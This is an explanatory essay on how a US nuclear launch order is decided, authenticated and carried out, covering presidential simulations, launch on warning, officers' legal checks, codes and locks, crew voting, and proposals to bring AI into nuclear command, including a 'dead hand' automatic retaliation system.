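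It is hard to tell from these reactions what a president would do in a real attack. Nixon was "visibly horrified" by the war plan, but he later told *Time* magazine that on four occasions as president he had considered using nuclear weapons. No president has yet had to decide whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

Few presidents are known to have practised the decision. A general told Odom in 1977 that Nixon had avoided the subject of the war plan and that Ford was "hardly enthusiastic" about it. On 6 October that year, Carter became the first president to take part in a simulated attack. The organisers chose to simulate an attack by Soviet land-based missiles because missiles from submarines would have left only minutes of warning and no time for discussion. The National Security Archive has published many of the surviving records.

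When Carter picked up the telephone, more than 20 people were on the line. David Aaron, his deputy national security adviser, remembered "a cacophony of voices" and Carter asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Brzezinski later told the defence secretary to limit the number of people on future calls. A smaller call is easier to follow, but it includes fewer people who might notice a mistake or object.

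The briefing for these exercises listed three possible responses to a surprise attack. At least two were major strikes, which probably meant hundreds of warheads and possibly well over a thousand. The smaller one was supposed to limit deaths and leave the Soviet government able to negotiate. Carter found the handbook too complicated. Its designers had spent years guessing what a president would need, "without a single clue from the President", according to a White House staff paper. They simplified it after the exercise, but the records do not show Carter questioning the targets.

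In 1982 Reagan sat in on parts of a large nuclear exercise but did not play the president. Public evidence does not clearly show whether any president since Carter has taken part in a simulation like his.

Carter later wrote that every serious candidate for president must decide whether he would be willing to use nuclear weapons, and that he had been ready to do so. Yet when asked about retaliation years afterwards, he found it difficult to talk about and said, "I didn't see the rationality." His decision in the 1977 exercise is still secret. He probably ordered a retaliatory strike, but historians do not know whether he did so before or after the imaginary missiles landed.

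### Launch now or wait

The argument for launching before incoming missiles land is often called "use it or lose it", because a president who waits might lose the missiles in the silos. In *The Button*, a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, former defense secretary William Perry and Tom Collina warn that this pressure could push a president into launching before anyone has confirmed the attack. Reagan expressed a similar worry in his memoirs, writing that a president might have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. He asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?"

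But the submarines could still retaliate, and Dumbacher notes that no rule requires the president to launch when the sensors report incoming missiles. He may "ride out" the attack, accepting the first explosions and responding afterwards. Millions of Americans might die while he waited, but launching would not stop the missiles already in flight.

Weaver argues that the pressure to launch is serious only in a large surprise attack. On an ordinary day, some submarines are in port and no bombers are on alert, so the land-based missiles make up a big share of the weapons ready to fire. In a crisis, the president could send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, and losing the land-based missiles would then matter much less. But Knight-Boyle points out that an enemy might see these preparations as a sign that the United States was about to attack.

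In a stronger version of "use it or lose it", the president loses the ability to give orders. The National Security Archive suggests that the Joint Chiefs might have advised Carter against waiting in 1977 partly because the command posts were so vulnerable. An official who took part in these exercises remembered one in which the attackers destroyed the command and intelligence centres, and "the exercise ground to a halt". Surviving submarines do not solve this problem. Airborne command posts help, and Blair (2020) argues in *Loose cannons* for a command system robust enough that the president would never need to launch on warning.

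A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *L* be the extra harm that waiting would cause if it is real, such as losing missiles or the chance to respond. Let *W* be the harm from launching if the alarm is false, which would mean starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or:

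*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

No one can measure these harms, but invented numbers show how much they matter. If a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as the extra harm from waiting, the president should launch only if he is more than about 91% sure that the attack is real. If it would be a hundred times as bad, he should be more than 99% sure. The single-sensor alarm in the earlier example, which was 78% likely to be real, would not be enough in either case. But if he thought the two harms were equal, he would launch at anything over 50%. Surviving submarines and sturdy command posts reduce *L*, so the president has good reason to demand more certainty before he launches.

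The formula leaves out deterrence, the main reason officials have given for keeping the option to launch on warning. A directive Reagan signed in 1981 treated it as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive (2019). If Soviet planners could not rule out a prompt launch, they could not count on destroying the American missiles in their silos. Odom had already raised doubts about the option in 1979, soon after it entered the war plan. Keeping Moscow uncertain requires the missiles to stay ready to fire, so some of the pressure on the president remains.

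Defenders of the option also say that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack today. This is persuasive in calm times, when such an attack would make no sense, but less so during a war with Russia, when everyone would already expect the worst.

### Where an unlawful order could stop

Many people worry more about a president ordering a nuclear strike with no attack under way than about one responding to an attack. In November 2017, amid concern about President Donald Trump's temperament and his threats against North Korea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on this danger. According to *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017), it was the first time a congressional committee had discussed nuclear launch authority since 1976.

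Kehler told the senators that the military must obey legal orders but not illegal ones, as PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reported. He said that three principles from the law of armed conflict apply to nuclear weapons as they do to any others:

1. Necessity: the strike must be needed for a legitimate military purpose.
2. Distinction: the attacker must aim at military targets and not at civilians.
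3. Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Kehler later told Knight-Boyle how he would have applied them as STRATCOM commander. If the president had called without warning to ask for a strike, Kehler would first have asked his own operations centre what was going on. He would then have asked whether there were extreme circumstances and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he thought he should tell the president "we need more information" before any refusal.

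Other accounts suggest that officers would be more likely to negotiate than to refuse outright. General John Hyten, another former STRATCOM commander, said that officers who received an illegal order would offer the president legal ways to achieve the same aim. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to disobedience.

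The few people in a position to question the president's order are the senior officers at the command centre and the STRATCOM commander, who can see the warning data and speak to the president. The crews who fire the missiles receive an order without the reasons for it, so they cannot judge whether it is legal. Feaver told the Senate that the military presumes an order is legal if it comes through the proper chain of command. If a machine converted the president's choice directly into a launch order, the process would no longer include the officers who know enough to object.

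### How far to trust the officers

Kehler and Weaver are confident that this check would stop a president who wanted to start a nuclear war for no reason. Weaver says, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it". Kehler accepts that the officers could theoretically just go along with an illegal order, but he calls this "implausible".

Feaver agrees with them in part. He told the senators that the president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow him down. All three witnesses at the hearing pointed to existing safeguards and urged Congress to be careful about changing them. But Feaver also thought it might be time for Congress to examine the system, according to Duke Today (2017).

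Senator Ed Markey was much less reassured, and did not think the country should be "trusting the generals to be a check on the President". Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, object that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is "unreliable" and sets a bad constitutional precedent. An officer who blocks an elected president on his own reading of the law weakens civilian control of the military, which Truman took charge of the bomb to protect. Betts and Waxman would rather have other officials certify certain orders in advance.

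An officer who refused the order would also be taking a serious personal risk. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years in prison in peacetime and the death penalty in war. An officer who is sure that an order is illegal has a duty to refuse it, but one who only suspects that it is illegal has strong reasons to obey. The officers receiving the order are not lawyers. Military lawyers would almost certainly give an opinion if there were time, but no court would review the order before launch.

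Even Weaver, who is not very worried about a president suddenly going mad in peacetime, says there is little protection against "the president being erratic in a war". During a war, it is much easier to argue that a strike is necessary and proportionate. He thinks, for example, that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if the president could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

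That example also shows why the legal check would do little to stop a mistaken launch under attack. The officers can judge an order only by the facts they believe, so if a false alarm convinces them that missiles are about to kill millions of Americans, an order to strike back may look legal. The duty to refuse also does not cover an order that is legal but a terrible idea.

The officers' check is therefore much weaker when the military alerts the president to an apparent missile attack than when the president orders a strike on his own initiative. In an apparent attack, the officers questioning his order would be the same people who had just told him that the country was under attack.

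### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice been worried enough about a president to add a check of their own. In 1974, shortly before Nixon resigned, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became alarmed by Nixon's erratic behaviour. He told military officials to go to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out an emergency order from the president. Knight-Boyle writes that they were to seek approval, while Kos and Gibbons write only that they were to inform one of the two men. Requiring approval would have given Schlesinger and Kissinger a veto, while requiring notice would only have delayed the order. Schlesinger had no legal authority to enforce either requirement.

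In the last months of Trump's first term, American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared an attack. Milley called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to say that none was coming. After rioters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, he told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He later testified that he was certain Trump had not intended to attack China.

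Milley's instruction was easier to defend than Schlesinger's. The existing procedure already gave the chairman a place in the decision conference, so Milley could say he was reminding officers to follow it. Kissinger, as secretary of state, had no comparable role in passing on a military order. But Knight-Boyle notes that the officers were not obliged to follow either instruction, and that once they called, there might have been little either man could do. Milley could have advised Trump against a lawful order, but he could not have stopped it.

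## Codes, launch messages, crews and keys

After the president chooses a strike, officers at the National Military Command Center check his identity, write the launch order and send it to the crews, who verify the order before firing. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within about five minutes of his decision. The checks guard against specific errors and abuses, such as an impostor on the line, a forged message or a crew acting alone, but not against an unwise order from the president.

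### Proving that the caller is the president

To confirm that they are talking to the president, the officers on the call challenge him to identify himself, and he replies with the right code from the biscuit. The check takes a few seconds. A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new random code, also called the Gold Code, every day, according to Knight-Boyle.

The code protects against an impostor, but it cannot launch anything. A thief with the card would still have to reach the command center and convince the officers there that he was the president. The officers also cannot tell from a correct code whether the president is sober, well informed or in his right mind.

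Accounts differ on whether anyone else has to confirm that the order came from the president. The Congressional Research Service writes that the defence secretary might do so, or that an officer at the command center might do so instead. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, calls the defence secretary's confirmation a widespread misconception. The two accounts differ little in practice, because if a duty officer can confirm the order, the defence secretary has no veto. Therefore, as Feaver told PBS, "there's not a two-man rule at the very top". The rule, which prevents anyone from carrying out a critical nuclear step alone, starts below the president.

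### Lost and mislaid cards

The best-documented loss of a biscuit happened after President Reagan was shot in 1981. He had already been separated from the aide with the football when hospital staff stripped him for surgery, and the card went with his clothes. Knight-Boyle writes that the staff threw the clothes away and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can. The National's *How the US president can order a nuclear strike from a 'football'* mentions only a plastic hospital bag, but in both accounts Reagan lost control of the card.

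President Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months without anyone finding out, but this story is less certain. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs at the end of Clinton's presidency, told a version of it in his memoirs, so it is more than gossip, but it depends on former officials' recollections. It is also hard to reconcile with a code that changes every day, unless Clinton's staff replaced the card much less often. The story that President Carter sent his codes to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket is only a rumour.

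A lost card is more likely to prevent an authorized launch than to cause an unauthorized one. Whoever finds it is very unlikely to start a war with it, but a president without it might be unable to prove who he is during an attack.

### Writing and sending the order

Five rotating teams of about two dozen people staff the National Military Command Center, according to Inkstick's *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more*. The team on duty listens to the president's conversation with his advisers and can begin preparing the order before he decides. After the president identifies himself, the team puts his choice into an Emergency Action Message and sends it over several communications channels at once. Knight-Boyle thinks this could take one minute, and Blair thinks it could take a couple.

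The launch message is about 150 characters long. It specifies the strike plan and the time to begin, and includes the codes the crews need. The fixed format reduces the risk that someone along the chain of command will mishear or misinterpret the president's words, but it also leaves out the reasons for the order.

The command center normally sends the message directly to the missile, submarine and bomber crews and to the other command posts at the same time, so STRATCOM's commander would receive it when the crews do. Blair writes that STRATCOM could try to send a cancellation, but that it would almost certainly arrive too late. Any senior officer who wants to object has to do so before the message goes out.

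People at the command posts can also make mistakes. Blair says that during one exercise STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He does not say when this happened or how it was discovered, so it is hard to tell how dangerous it was. The crews' own check should catch this kind of error.

Each crew keeps sealed cards in a locked safe for checking orders. When an order arrives, the crew opens the safe and compares the codes on a card with those in the message. If the codes match, the crew knows that the message came from someone with access to the military's launch codes. Otherwise, the order is not valid.

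The launch crew does not know whether the person who gave the order was the president. Blair, who served as a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 according to the National Park Service, writes that officers like him could not have told a presidential order from an unauthorised one that used the right codes. The main protection against misuse at a command post is the other people working there.

### Three codes that people confuse

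The United States uses three sets of nuclear codes with different purposes, and the president cannot launch missiles by typing in the codes he carries.

| Code | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | The president, on the biscuit | Proves to the command center that the speaker is the president |
| Authentication codes | The command posts, with matching sealed cards in the crews' safes | Prove to the crews that the order came from a command post |
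| Unlock codes | The command posts, which send them to the crews in the launch order | Make the weapons able to respond to a launch command |

Even official descriptions can blur these differences. Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *The myth of the big red button* that the National Security Agency and STRATCOM provide the codes to enable and launch a missile "to the president and to missileers". Blair and Knight-Boyle say, more precisely, that the president never holds the launch codes. Wiese was summarising the whole system in one sentence, and both the president and the crews do receive codes of some kind.

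### How the weapons got their locks

The first coded locks were for weapons in Europe. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and President Kennedy worried about who could use them. Officials wanted locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons until there were plans to fit them with locks.

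On 6 June 1962, Kennedy decided to buy locks, officially called "permissive action links" (PALs), for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons assigned to American as well as allied forces, so his concern was not limited to allied forces. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the work one of the government's most urgent projects.

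The long-range forces took much longer to get locks. Blair dates them to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silo missiles and 1997 for submarine missiles.

Blair has long claimed that the silo missiles had a lock of sorts before 1977, but that its code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force denied this to Congress, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied by quoting a 1973 technical manual that told crews to keep the switches on the enabling panel at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code.

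He also quoted Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, according to which the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, crews would receive the code only in a launch order. The history does not mention zeros, and the Air Force may have meant that a panel left at zero was not using a code at all. But Blair is right on the important point, that crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to enable their missiles.

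The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. Each would have to work more shifts, so it decided to let one member of each crew sleep on duty. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. According to Blair, crews had already been napping in violation of the rule. The new lock made up for the loss of a second person watching, and it was probably a better safeguard than a rule people were ignoring. It automated part of a human check without making an authorised launch any easier to start by mistake.

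### Firing the land-based missiles

The Air Force divides its Minuteman III missiles into squadrons of 50. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron from separate underground launch centres. In Blair's time, a crew had primary responsibility for 10 missiles and served as a backup for the other 40. When an order arrives, each crew goes through the same steps:

1. The officers compare the message with their sealed card, which guards against a false order.
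2. They enter the number of the strike plan to give the missiles their targets. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean, so that an accidental launch would be less likely to kill people.
3. They use the unlock code to enable the missiles. An Air Force code controller told Wiese that this is like cocking a pistol.
4. At the time given in the order, both officers turn their keys simultaneously. This counts as one vote to launch, and neither officer can cast it alone.

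Blair practised this so often that he could do it by heart in a minute or two. Practice helps a crew avoid mistakes under pressure, but Blair warns that one wrong digit could select a different war plan and destroy Moscow instead of missile silos in Siberia. The second officer has very little time to notice such an error.

The Air Force also screens the people who do this work through its Personnel Reliability Program, which looks for mental, physical and personal problems that might make someone unfit to handle nuclear weapons. Wiese explains that the program should remove officers who might launch without an order as well as those who might not turn their keys when ordered. Rules and screening do not prevent every lapse. Air Force records that Blair cites list nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, including mechanical failures and some deliberate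 violations of safety rules.

Equipment can fail too. According to a 1962 Minuteman manual, one type of alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met and that one more error or fault could start a countdown. Blair says that security teams sometimes responded to signs of an accidental launch by parking a truck on top of the silo, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

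Officials and critics disagree about how well the present system would resist a cyberattack. One officer told Wiese that the missile complex is "off the grid" in most situations and that nobody could hack in. Blair argues that a missile will respond to the right code whoever sends it, and that officials cannot guarantee that the launch circuits are free of malicious software, partly because some components come from abroad. Isolation protects the missiles much better against an intruder on the internet than against a compromised component. Knight-Boyle expects the risk to grow as modern digital equipment replaces the old.

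### Two votes out of five

A squadron's missiles launch if two of its five crews vote to launch, so a single crew can neither start a nuclear war nor prevent an authorised launch by refusing to vote. Wiese adds that other crews can override one that tries to block a launch.

It is possible to work out how many failures this rule can tolerate. Let *q* be the probability that a crew does not vote, whether because it refuses, makes a mistake or never receives the order. If the crews fail independently of one another, the launch fails only when no crew votes or exactly one does. The probability that it succeeds is:

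1 − *q*⁵ − 5(1 − *q*)*q*⁴

The 5 is there because any of the five crews could be the only one to vote. If *q* is 20%, the chance that no crew votes is 0.03% and the chance that exactly one votes is 0.64%, so the launch succeeds about 99.3% of the time. The table compares this with the opposite extreme, in which anything that stops one crew stops all five.

| Chance that a crew does not vote | Launch succeeds if crews are independent | Launch succeeds if all crews act alike |
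|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 90% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 80% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 20% |

Requiring a second vote reduces reliability only slightly. If each crew had a 20% chance of failing, the launch would succeed 99.3% of the time with two votes required, compared with 99.97% with one. But the second vote makes a rogue launch much less likely. If each crew had a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without an order, the risk for the squadron would be about 1 in 2,000 with one vote required and about 1 in 10 million with two. Since 1977, rogue crews would also have needed the unlock code.

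Real crews are not fully independent, because they have the same training, use the same procedures and depend on the same message. A damaged communications link could cut off all five, and Blair writes that nuclear explosions could have destroyed his launch centre and its four backups. If there were a 10% chance of a shared failure like this, and each crew otherwise had a 20% chance of failing on its own, the launch would succeed only about 89% of the time, and nearly all of the failures would come from the shared cause.

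Several crews could also refuse at once for the same reason, such as alarming news about the president that they had all heard. Training makes refusal less likely. Crews practise launching hundreds of times, and Blair and his fellow trainees signed statements that they were willing to do it for real. The rogue-launch figure also depends on crews acting independently, so it would not apply to two crews who planned a launch together.

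Given these numbers, it is hard to argue that crews are the weak point in carrying out an order. Even if one crew in five failed, replacing all of them with perfect machines would raise the chance of a launch by less than one percentage point. Machines would not launch either if a broken communications link kept the order from reaching them. The case for replacing crews would be stronger if about half of them were likely to refuse, but there is no public evidence of that.

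The crews are also a weak check on a bad order. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Refusals by four officers in four different crews would stop the ground launch, since each refusal would block that crew's vote. But the officers would have to reach the same decision within a minute or two, and even then an aircraft might be able to launch the missiles.

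Replacing the crews would not save much time. In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, and the crews need about two to check the order and prepare the missiles. Even a minute could still affect whether some missiles launch before they are hit, because the last ones would leave their silos at about the moment the first Russian warheads landed.

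### Submarines

Other crews cannot outvote a submarine crew, so more of the checks take place on board. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, open a safe to get the key they need to fire. Knight-Boyle reports that the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer must all take part in the launch. Even the whole crew cannot fire without the unlock code.

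The submarine also has to rise to launch depth and prepare the missiles' guidance systems. It can then fire a missile every 15 seconds. Most accounts put the first launch about 15 minutes after the order, but *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives 12. Some of the difference may be because its figure is measured from the arrival of the message, while Blair's is measured from the president's decision.

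Blair also writes that if an order arrived when the military had not already raised its alert level, submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid. Surfacing would make the submarines easier to find, but unlike the silo missiles, they can wait. Checking a surprising order twice is a good safeguard against a mistake by the command post.

### Bombers

Bombers are by far the slowest to respond. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and ground crews would need 12 to 24 hours to load them from storage bunkers. After receiving a launch order, bomber crews would check it against the authentication codes they hold and use the code in the message to unlock the weapons.

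Bomber crews would fly for about eight hours from bases in the United States before firing cruise missiles or continuing to their targets to drop bombs. Because they can still turn back during the flight, a mistaken order to bombers is much less dangerous than a mistaken order to launch missiles. Sending the order a minute sooner would also make almost no difference to such a long flight.

### The command posts in the air

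An attack might destroy the Pentagon before anyone there could send the order. STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska could take over, and Blair thinks it would be the most likely replacement. If both were destroyed, the job would pass to aircraft.

The E-4B, a militarised Boeing 747, is the airborne backup to the National Military Command Center. One is always ready to take off within minutes, and it carries the codes and radios needed to send a launch order. The E-6B, a smaller aircraft based on the Boeing 707, is the backup to STRATCOM's operations centre. Its crew can pass an order to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and can launch the Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground crews cannot.

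During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command kept one of its command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air around the clock with a general on board. Blair worked for a time as a support officer for it and had doubts about it. Its long-range communications were unreliable, and studies suggested that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could damage its electronics so badly that the pilot would lose control. He writes that the military has since protected its command aircraft against these pulses, but he still doubts the command system as a whole would survive for long.

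These aircraft mainly serve the "always" half of the rule. But someone has to guard the codes at each extra post that can send an order.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering, who had served in Vietnam, was training to become a missile launch officer. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. By the usual account, he expected them to describe some safeguard. The Air Force removed him from the course. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975. Hering thought that anyone who might have to kill so many people needed to know the answer to his question, but the Air Force held that launch officers did not need to know it.

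A matching code card would have shown him that the order came through the right channel, but it would not have helped him judge the president's state of mind, the warning data or the advice the president had received.

Blair experienced this during a real alert one night in October of the same year, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours. The Pentagon ordered his crew in Montana to prepare to launch. He and his partner took out their keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. They did not know that Nixon was asleep, or that a group of his officials had ordered the worldwide alert without him. If a launch order with valid codes had followed, they could not have found out who had made the decision.

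Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* explains that orders are presumed lawful unless they are "patently illegal". Obeying an order usually protects service members from punishment, unless they knew it was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. But a plan number and a few codes would not make it obvious to an officer underground that a strike was unlawful, even if it was wildly disproportionate.

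The Air Force had a serious reason for not wanting crews to judge the president. If officers fired only when they were personally convinced, an enemy might doubt that the United States could retaliate, and crews would need far more information and time than they have. But the Air Force dismissed Hering without answering his question, and left it to the senior officers on the call with the president.

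## The case for a faster computerised order

The people who check a nuclear order need time, and a surprise attack would leave them very little. Computers could do much of their work in seconds. How much this would help depends on how much of the available time people use now and what they use it for.

### Where the minutes go

Public estimates are good enough for a rough time budget. The flight times in the table come from the Congressional Research Service. The times for carrying out the order are Blair's estimates, including 15 minutes for the submarines to fire. The Congressional Research Service quoted his figures in 2024 but left them out of a later version of the same paper.

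| Step | Missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Sending the order | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Checking the order and firing the land-based missiles | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Left for everything before the order, including the decision | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the president takes ten of the 27 minutes to decide, 17 are left to detect and assess the attack, find him, get his advisers on the line and brief him. Some outside analysts think he would have slightly less than ten. For a missile launched near the coast, all these steps and the decision must fit into 12 minutes. If officers needed 12 minutes to reach him with a usable assessment, he could not launch before impact, however fast the crews were.

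Sending the order and turning the keys automatically would save at most about three minutes for the land-based missiles, or four if sending takes a couple of minutes, as Blair has estimated elsewhere. The real saving would be smaller, because the silo lid would still have to open and the engines start. Submarines would gain even less, because software cannot make them rise to launch depth faster.

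Saving more than three minutes therefore requires speeding up the assessment or the decision. There is also a limit to how fast the assessment can be, because a faster computer would not bring a missile within range of the warning radars any sooner. But software can shorten the time people spend interpreting data, telephoning each other and briefing the president. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that the alarm of November 1979 was false. Halving that would give a president four more minutes, more than he would gain if machines replaced every launch crew.

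### A direct link from the president to the weapons

In the most literal version of a computerised order, the president would choose a strike on a secure device. The device would confirm his identity and send the order straight to the missiles, without a Pentagon team writing the message or crews turning keys.

The best argument for this design is that it could give the president much more time to deliberate. In Blair's timeline he has about seven minutes, and a direct link could give him ten. It would also remove some chances for human error, such as a command post sending a practice order as a real one. No crew could refuse the order, and an enemy could not block it by destroying the Pentagon and STRATCOM's headquarters, as long as the president and one working line survived.

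Few people defend such a link in public. The closest an official seems to have come is a proposal to use AI to route messages. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, told a conference in 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of many channels an enemy had compromised (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). His proposal is much closer to the sturdier radio link than to a direct launch, because it would make a real order more likely to arrive while people still wrote and checked the order.

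A direct link would give up much more, because it would cut out the officers on the call, who know enough to object. An impostor today would have to convince a room full of officers, but with a direct link he would only have to fool a device. Human error would still be possible, because the president, who has probably never practised, would have to enter the plan. Eliminating refusals would also gain little, since the earlier calculation showed that perfect machines would raise the chance of a launch by less than one percentage point even if one crew in five failed.

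The link would also be harder to build than it sounds, because it would have to replace or bypass much of the existing network and work during cyberattacks and after nuclear explosions. Cortino and Murphy already worry that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications to internet-like networks that may not be proven in all wartime conditions. An order that skipped the command posts would depend on such networks even more.

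Some of the delay in the present system is deliberate. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the designers of the coded locks meant them to slow the process and leave room for a last human check. If a president had ordered a launch seven minutes into the alarm of November 1979, a minute before it was found to be false, the three minutes needed to carry out the order would have been the only chance to stop it. That chance would have been poor, but a direct link would have removed it.

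### Software that advises people

Most officials who argue for AI in nuclear command want software that helps people understand an attack and prepare options but leaves the decision to the president. General Anthony Cotton, who then headed STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that AI could inform leaders faster but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, gave the same assurance at the conference where Neuman spoke.

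Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued for using AI in early warning at a public debate in January 2025, which Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered. She said that the minutes people spend working out what is happening leave them less time to decide whether to fire back. She thinks the United States should use software if it can recognise a launch or calculate a flight path any faster. Hays adds that clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more people on it. This is a much better reason for speed than the case for a direct link, because it would give people more time to exercise judgement.

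Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, took the other side of the debate. He had three main objections:

1. There is no data from a real nuclear war on which to train the software.
2. AI systems can fail suddenly in situations unlike those in their training data, and a nuclear crisis would be exactly that kind of situation.
3. Software that worked well for years in peacetime would teach people to trust it, so they might not question it when it failed. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

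Mineiro and Scharre are partly talking about different tasks. The military's satellites detect rocket launches all the time, and software could learn from these records to tell a rocket plume from sunlight on a cloud. There are no such records for judging whether five missiles are the start of a war, or whether a strange pattern on the screens is an attack or a broken chip. Scharre's first objection is strongest for these judgments, however capable the software is, because there are no real attacks on which to test it.

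His third objection applies to both tasks. If officers stop checking the sensors because the software is nearly always right, the country loses the separate check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The officers would need the original data as well as the computer's conclusion, and time to compare them, which would use up some of the minutes the software saved.

New satellites will make this more difficult. The Pentagon now relies on a few large satellites and is adding many smaller sensors. Hays notes that the existing warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but some of the newer systems have not. Software could combine all this data into one clear picture, but an officer might not know how much of it came from the less reliable sensors. An enemy could also try to corrupt the data the software learns from. Neuman similarly argued for keeping a human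 in the loop because no one can trust the output if the input data is corrupt.

The biggest time saving these officials described would come when a president asks for a strike that existing plans do not cover. TWZ quotes Cotton saying he would like to answer that STRATCOM will have options in "a couple of minutes", where now he might have to ask for a couple of hours. That could be very useful in a regional war, when no incoming missile limits the time to decide. But in a surprise attack the president would be choosing from the black book, so faster planning would not add to his ten minutes. It could even remove a useful delay, because lawyers and planners now use those hours to examine a new strike before the president sees it.

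Other uses of AI would save no time in an attack but carry less risk. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict equipment failures and plan maintenance. Fewer breakdowns would help the "always" half of the rule without weakening "never", as long as people could still find faults the software missed.

Officials describe the human's role differently. Cotton and Gebara describe the president making a decision, while Neuman described the human in the loop as someone who would "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". A person who does only that could confirm that a message was accurate without asking whether anyone should send it.

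### Retaliation the president chooses in advance

The best-known American proposal for automatic retaliation appears in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. They suggested that the president decide in peacetime how to respond to different attacks. If an attack came, an AI system would detect it, pick the response from the options the president had approved, and order the launch.

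*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a sceptical report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed up Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving artificial intelligence "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin had expected comparisons with science fiction. They also admitted that AI was "no panacea" and might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They said their main concern was to make people face the problem, whichever solution they chose.

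Their second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years after the first, was more specific and described a system with two modes. In manual mode, the software would process the warning data and show the president the option closest to the one he had chosen in advance, and he would still have to decide. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to his earlier choice and authorise the response itself. A president might switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so.

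Lowther and McGiffin support two designs. Their manual mode would provide a version of the advice that Cotton and Mineiro want. Only their automatic mode is a dead hand, a system that would order or enable retaliation if the leadership were destroyed. It could launch even if the leadership were still alive.

#### Is warning time really shrinking?

Lowther and McGiffin first argue that new weapons leave less time to respond. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At Mach 5, the speed they give for these missiles, it would travel roughly 350 miles in that time. A submarine or ship off the coast could hit Washington from that distance, but the missile silos are much further inland. Such a weapon would therefore be a bigger threat to the president than to the land-based missiles.

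Hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched on a large rocket and then glide through the atmosphere, could reach the silos from Russia. At about Mach 20, they would take around 25 minutes to travel 5,500 miles, so they are not much faster than an ordinary missile. But they can manoeuvre, which makes their target hard to predict until near the end of the flight. The president would have almost as much time as with an ordinary missile, but would know less about the attack.

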